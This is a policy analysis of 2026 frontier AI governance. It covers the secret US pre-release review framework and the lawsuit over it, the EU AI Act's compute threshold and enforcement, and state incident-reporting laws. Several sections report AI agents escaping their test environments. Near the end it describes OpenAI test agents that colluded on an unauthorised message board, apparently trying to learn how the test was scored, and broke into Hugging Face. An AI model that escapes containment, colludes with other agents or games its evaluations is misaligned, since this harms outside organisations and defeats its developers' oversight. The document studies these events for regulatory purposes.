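The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the position of a large American company in the summer of 2026, but the evidence does not establish that the scheme works as a licensing system, which would stop developers who do not apply. The test would be whether the government retaliated against a developer that launched a highly capable model without review. The Congressional Research Service worries about the opposite problem, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in the government's knowledge. A scheme can have both faults if it puts heavy pressure on companies that depend on Washington's goodwill and none on the rest.

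### The framework of August

Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unsettled how the review process would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On Monday 3 August, an official announced that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

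The White House would not disclose the contents of its AI framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The White House showed the framework to selected technology firms in August, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers, according to a Semafor report cited in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

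Leaving out the open-source developers may have an innocent explanation. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose makers do not release their code. If that is right, open-source developers had less need to read it, but the review would also miss the models whose release is hardest to undo. The order does not require such a limit.

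In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was not known whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with other countries. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release, so such a ban would remove one of the few outside sources of evidence about American models.

### The lawsuit for the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that Allen writes for, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September in federal court in Washington, complaining of a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Berg (2026), *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The group also asked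 for a preliminary injunction requiring the release of the unclassified material by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming the trusted partners, the records on the government's legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, apparently the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the government refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

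The refusal came with an index that describes each document without revealing it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, sets out the entries, which come to 60 pages in all:

- The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for privileged communications.
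- A seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government says is privileged. It offers this as the record on its legal authority.
- Emails and one Commerce Department letter, 28 records in all, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. Here the government cites national security, the same 2015 law and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists.

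The government says that it cannot reasonably separate any passage for release. That is hard to believe of the framework. The published order already gives the 30-day window, the purpose of the trusted partners and the name of the official who sets the threshold. The framework is a seven-page document on the same scheme, so it presumably repeats some of this.

The national-security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. This exemption protects properly classified information, but Constantin reported that the framework was unclassified, and a White House spokesperson told the press that officials would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. The document may contain a few classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Either might justify deleting some lines, but would not easily justify withholding all seven pages.

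The claim of privilege looks stronger for the draft order than for the finished framework. American courts generally do not let an agency use the privilege for internal deliberation to withhold a policy it has adopted, and the government had shown a draft of the framework to three companies. The government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which is broader and may serve it better.

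The partner emails listed in the index run from 25 June, when the restricted release of GPT-5.6 seems to have begun, to 17 September. The framework was finished five weeks after the first email, so officials were clearing partners for "covered" models before they had completed the document that explains the process. The record on legal authority predates the signed order by nine days and the framework by more than two months, so the government has identified no legal analysis of the scheme in its final form.

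By 4 December 2026 there were no news reports that a court had ruled on the refusal or that the framework had been published. Congress may obtain the framework before a court rules. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. A committee with subpoena power can demand the framework without using the Freedom of Information Act.

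### What a cyber benchmark needs to hide

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. It is plainly right about some parts. A good test of hacking ability may include unpatched flaws or copies of real government networks, and publishing it would help attackers. Publication would also make the test unreliable, because developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then show only memorization.

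These reasons for secrecy do not apply to everything around the tests. A school can publish its syllabus and pass mark while keeping the exam paper secret. The table similarly separates the parts of the review that could be published from those that could stay secret.

| Part of the review | Reason to hide it | Need it be secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, target systems and working exploits | Attackers could use them; developers could train on them | Yes |
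| Detailed results for one model | They could point attackers to its most useful skills | Often, at least until defenders have patched the flaws |
| The score that makes a model "covered" | A developer could aim just below it | Doubtful |
| The kinds of capability that count | A detailed list might expose weak defences | No, if the description is general |
| Standard of proof, time limits, possible outcomes, appeals | None apparent | No |
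| Names of trusted partners | They reveal customers and tell thieves where to find the model | Perhaps |
| Criteria for choosing partners | None apparent | No |

The score is the hardest threshold to publish, because a developer that knows it can train or present its model to fall slightly short. But in a voluntary scheme, a company can avoid review more easily by not taking part than by manipulating a test. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers, so a laboratory that submits several models will gradually learn where the threshold is, an advantage newcomers lack. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold least well from the companies with the most capable models.

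De Mooy cites export control as a precedent for publishing technical limits. For decades the government published limits such as the length in bits of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell from the key length whether the rules applied. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on compute or capability, with the tests themselves kept classified.

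The comparison is imperfect because anyone can measure the length of a key, but "cyber capability" has no natural unit. A developer who cannot see the test cannot interpret a score of 70. A public description in words would still help. For example, the government could say that it wants to examine any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. Companies would argue about what "well-defended" means, but most could tell whether their next model was anywhere near that capability.

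The government can also report on models without revealing its tests, as CAISI did when it published its assessments. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them within days of the June order. Officials could have a good reason to withhold particular findings, but none of the reasons above justifies stopping all public reports.

### One official who sets and applies the standard

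Even a secret standard can be reliable if somebody independent checks how officials apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this check is missing. On its reading of the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside body has the expertise and position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes adding independent research centres as assessors and publishing criteria for trusted partners.

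Many American agencies both write rules and apply them to individual companies. They are normally held accountable because a company can read the rule, receives reasons for the decision and can challenge both in court. The June order does not assure developers of any of these safeguards. Companies cannot show that the director's threshold is too low and covers harmless models, and the public will find out that it is too high only after an attack.

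The other officials the director consults provide some check, but they all work for the same president. CAISI is poorly placed to provide another. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its new closeness to the White House may bring it more money and influence, as some people argue, but an assessor that reports to the White House cannot independently confirm a White House process.

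The choice of trusted partners is even less structured. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August, with no published criteria for joining them. Early access is valuable because it lets a bank scan its systems with a new model before criminals get it. A rival bank that was not approved cannot learn why, or what it would have to change.

### The White House Accord

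On 29 September the president and the leaders of six technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's second voluntary scheme, which relies much more on the companies than the first. The president called it "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and in use, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an external auditor, and oversight by the board. The monitoring covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so the Accord's stated scope is broader than that of the June order.

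The signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
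- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring an auditor thus falls a month before the deadline for the standards, perhaps only because auditors need time to prepare. The larger difficulty is that the standards are internal. If each company writes its own, six auditors could all report full compliance even though the companies meet different levels of safety.

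The milestones also do not specify any test result that would require a company to delay a model, or any audit finding that would authorize an agency to intervene. They do not mention the August framework either, so a company could meet every date in the Accord and still not know whether its next model is "covered".

At the same meeting, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The administration published that conclusion about a sensitive cyber risk but gave no threshold for "immediate and widespread" that would let anyone check it.

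## The EU AI Act's published compute figure and its power of designation

The European Union publishes its main threshold for frontier models in the AI Act, which presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against attackers and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict the model only under separate and much vaguer conditions in the Act.

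### Two routes to "systemic risk"

The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety or society as a whole. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class of models with systemic risk consists of the most advanced models at a given time and any others with an equivalent impact. The models in this class may therefore change as the technology improves and society adapts to it.

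A model enters the class by the first route if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Companies plan the compute for a large training run well in advance, so they can give notice before the model exists. The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities rather than compute itself, so it would also apply to a developer whose model matched the best in the world on a tenth of the compute. That developer would have to judge for itself that its model had such capabilities.

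The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company would have a good case if its expensive training run had produced a model that scored below much smaller ones. Anthropic probably could not have removed Fable 5 from the class by pointing to its classifiers, because they blocked some uses of the model's capabilities but left the capabilities intact. The Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", so the developer bears the burden of proof.

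By the other route, the European Commission designates a model itself, whatever its training compute, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
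- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

Among the Annex's criteria, only the one for business users has a numerical threshold, and the Annex assigns no weights to the criteria. Designation is therefore a standard in Kaplow's sense. It covers models that the compute rule misses, but it also means that a developer below 10²⁵ FLOP cannot be sure that its model will stay outside the class.

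The scientific panel can prompt a designation by issuing a "qualified alert". It needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or that it belongs in the class. An alert on the second ground requires no sign of danger. The panel must give the European Commission the relevant facts and its reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members, so a majority is 31 votes. The Commission then decides whether to act.

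### Estimating the training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

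6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly three times the EU figure but only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP that California uses.

A company can check the result against its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would need about 78 days to reach 2.7 × 10²⁵. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, accept estimates based on either the model's design or the hardware, provided the developer believes them accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size would not change this model's status, but it could change the status of a model close to the threshold.

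The same formula gives very different results for other designs. All four models here are hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| A smaller model with more data | 75 billion | 60 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| A model of 600 billion parameters that uses a fraction of them at a time | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
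| A larger model with more data | 600 billion | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The third model, a mixture of experts, sends each token through only part of the network. It has twice as many parameters as the first model but needs less than a seventh of the compute.

The Act's preamble counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A developer that counts only the main training run may underestimate the total. The European Commission also uses a lower figure to decide which models are "general-purpose" at all. Its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* defines these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. They carry lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

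### What compute predicts and what it misses

More training compute generally makes a model better at a wide range of tasks, and it is expensive, so a high threshold picks out ambitious models from well-funded companies. The preamble sets a stricter test by requiring thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. Compute predicts generality fairly well but risk much less well. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying model, so the compute figure cannot distinguish the version with strong safeguards from the one without.

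Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, developers could match the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP model after two years with about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The newer model's developer could not tell from the compute figure that it had to notify anyone.

The Act counts later training, but a little of it can change a model a lot. If a company used an extra 5 percent of compute to teach the example model to break into computer systems, the total would rise only from 2.7 to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Other companies can also retrain a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

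The 10²⁵ FLOP figure also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more time, so this computation may determine whether a model can find a way into a bank's network. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the example model. A billion such answers would use more than twice as much computation as the model's training did.

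These faults would be serious in a measure of danger, but they are tolerable in a screen. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some testing and paperwork. The Commission can correct for a dangerous model below the line by designating it, but the developer of such a model believes it has nothing to report, so the screen depends on the panel and the AI Office to look for these models.

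### What the Commission must show before it intervenes

Only one of the Commission's powers in the table is expressly limited to models with systemic risk. The conditions come from Articles 91 to 93 and from a procedural regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026.

| Power | What the Commission must show | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Any general-purpose model |
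| Evaluate a model for compliance | The information it received was insufficient | Any general-purpose model |
| Evaluate a model for systemic risk | No set level of evidence | Models with systemic risk |
| Demand mitigation | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | No express limit |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No express limit |
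| Block a model temporarily | Urgency because of a risk of serious damage, and a *prima facie* breach of the Act | No express limit |

The compute figure determines which developers must produce evidence about systemic risk, and the European Commission judges case by case what that evidence justifies. A developer therefore cannot infer from the figure how likely the Commission is to recall its model. The Commission may never do more than question the developer of a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the wording of Article 93 allows it to seek the withdrawal of a model at 10²⁴.

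The European Commission can easily start an evaluation. It may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a panel alert, which implies that it can also do so without one, though the AI Office has to consult the AI Board. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to the model's weights and to everything that the company's own employees can reach. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which addresses a weakness of safety testing, since a developer can learn to pass tests that it can watch.

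The temporary block in the same regulation is the nearest European equivalent of the order against Fable 5. *Prima facie* means the evidence would establish a breach if nobody rebutted it, which is a fairly low standard for taking a product off the market. Urgency can justify the low standard, since harm may occur while officials investigate. But the Commission must also find that the developer has probably broken the Act, so it cannot use this power against a company that has met all its obligations, however dangerous the model. The provision sets no end date for a block.

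#### The developer's rights

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a "request" for measures under Article 93. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lutnick's settlement with Anthropic was also based on commitments, but under the AI Act the Commission would have to adopt such commitments in a formal decision.

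Article 94 of the Act, as recorded in the AI law database ETO AGORA, gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. By comparison, Anthropic had 90 minutes and, by its account, was given only verbal evidence.

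Developers have broader rights when the Commission proposes a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the file in full. The internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel stay confidential, so the company may never learn how the panel's members argued about its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

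These rights help a developer contest the evidence, but they do not set how much evidence is enough. The AI Office faces a similar difficulty. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that the companies partly write, including what counts as "safe" and when a company has tested enough. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The Office could then compare companies, but it would still have to decide which choices are good enough before it could call a concern "substantiated".

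### Changing the figure

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, through a "delegated act" that it drafts under a power in the statute. Article 51 requires it to use this power to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission can amend the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. The 10²³ figure for general-purpose models is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

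The figure was still 10²⁵ in late November 2026, and there is no public sign of a draft to change it. The EU's first substantive amendment of the Act, the "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The AI Office does monitor the technology, and on 16 November it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

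One reason for the delay may be that it is unclear whether the figure should go up or down. The Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the figure. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given capability then takes less compute. But as hardware becomes more efficient, more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP and the figure no longer singles out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. Raising it fits the Act's wording better, since the Act defines the class by comparison with the best models of the day. However, a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model is released, unless society has built defences in the meantime.

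Legislators could provide for updates to a law in other ways. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to its definitions each year, which leaves the decision with elected members but makes it slower. A formula, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model, would adjust automatically, but it would make a company's duties depend on its rivals' training runs, which are often secret. It would also exempt older models whether or not they had become less dangerous. Delegated acts avoid these problems, but they depend on the Commission deciding to use them.

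### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. In between, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

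The Office sent its first binding requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two groups, one on safety and one on copyright. The safety requests covered security, independent outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

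Published counts of the recipients differ. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* cites the Commission's figure of more than 30 for the safety and copyright requests combined. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her numbers fit the Commission's total, so Mondaq probably attributed the whole total to the copyright requests. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model, so developers received some of the expected standard along with the questions.

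Most attention has gone to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office questioned the two companies on the panel's advice. No qualified alert has become public, so the panel seems to have influenced the case without using its formal power to issue one.

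On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as admitting that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

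In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no fines or restrictions on any model.

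A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act applies to a model under test. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official has said that the rules do not apply during testing but take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The legal experts can cite the Act's exemptions for research and development before a product is sold. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, and that the duty to notify can begin before training ends. The Commission's position is strongest if the company was already selling the model when the test went wrong. If the exemptions cover models not yet on sale, such a model could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and attack a European company before the most important duties began.

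## Incidents as triggers in state law and in the agent breaches of 2026

Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to report certain incidents. California's law was already in force in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. But the law probably did not require a report, because most of its definition of a reportable incident covers only events that kill or injure someone or cause vast damage.

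### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its safety framework and audit duties until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws set a national standard in practice, since developers operate their models in all three states.

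The laws apply to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is almost word for word the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four events:

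- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

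A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

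Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. On its most natural reading, the catastrophic risk clause requires harm as large as the definition of that term specifies, though a prosecutor might argue that a smaller harm of the same kind is enough. On that reading, if an AI agent locked a hospital out of its records for a day, at a cost of 20 million dollars but without hurting a patient, the incident would not be reportable unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

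The reporting rules differ more than the definition does.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
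| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| First anonymised public summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

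The event that triggers a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigators conclude that the event meets the definition. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard of proof. The New York bill's sponsor also stressed this difference from California's law in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

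### Whether a state can stop a model

None of the three laws lets a regulator halt, restrict or recall a model because of an incident. The agencies must review the reports developers file and may pass them to other parts of government. The attorney general can sue for a fine if a large developer fails to report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

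Of the three acts, New York's and Illinois's come closest to giving the state power to stop a model, through a filing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models. If a developer doesn't file, the agency can hold a hearing and then impose a penalty of $1,000 a day. An attorney general seeking a court order to shut down a dangerous model would have to rely on some other state law, which the three acts leave intact.

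New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves had determined to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It would also have let the attorney general seek injunctions, as well as fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, as Willkie (2025) reported. Its definition of a "safety incident" included events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, so an event could qualify before anyone was hurt.

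*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment that would follow. The amendment replaced the definition with California's, dropped the injunctions and postponed the law to 2027. Without the amendment, the act would have taken effect 90 days after signing, around 19 March 2026.

### The federal definitions of October 2026

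On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. They cover a much wider set of events than the state laws do. The agencies use "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. As quoted in National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight.

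An agent that made an unauthorised payment or wrote to an outsider without permission could meet this definition, which does not require injury, a minimum loss or deception. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition of a control incident. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event does not count. This makes sense if the purpose is to learn when agents depart from their orders by themselves, but less sense to a victim, who suffers the same break-in either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this gap. It adds that the guidance mainly addresses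 the organisations that run the tests, while none of the outside organisations affected in the recent incidents was training or testing such an agent.

This guidance does not require anyone to report a control incident. Under it, developers should first meet any legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share more with CAISSI and the NSA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, similarly separates sharing from reporting. It defines sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event.

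State law could make federal guidance binding. California and New York let their agencies designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document then violates state law if it doesn't comply. Illinois requires its agency to make such designations, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes. The October practices probably don't qualify, since an invitation to share information is hardly equivalent to a duty to report within 72 hours.

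### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

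SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. OpenAI is a large developer by revenue, and the model's training very probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, although companies rarely publish that figure. The test setting also makes no difference, because the law applies to a developer's frontier models whether or not they have been released, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The EU's rules are less clear on this point.

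The harm-based clauses almost certainly do not apply, because no deaths or injuries have been reported, nor any property damage close to a billion dollars. The agents did engage in an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the three causes of catastrophe listed in the definition, but no catastrophe resulted.

That leaves the deception clause, and each of its elements is open to argument:

- *Deceptive techniques.* The agents broke OpenAI's isolation rule by talking to one another. But breaking a rule is not the same as deceiving the person who set it. A prosecutor would need evidence that they concealed the board or misled the systems monitoring them.
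- *To subvert controls or monitoring.* METR's account of the agents' aims suggests that evading OpenAI was at most a means to an end. The statute does not explain whether a means is enough.
- *Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.* OpenAI could point out that the whole event happened in a test. However, "this behavior" in the statute most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking.
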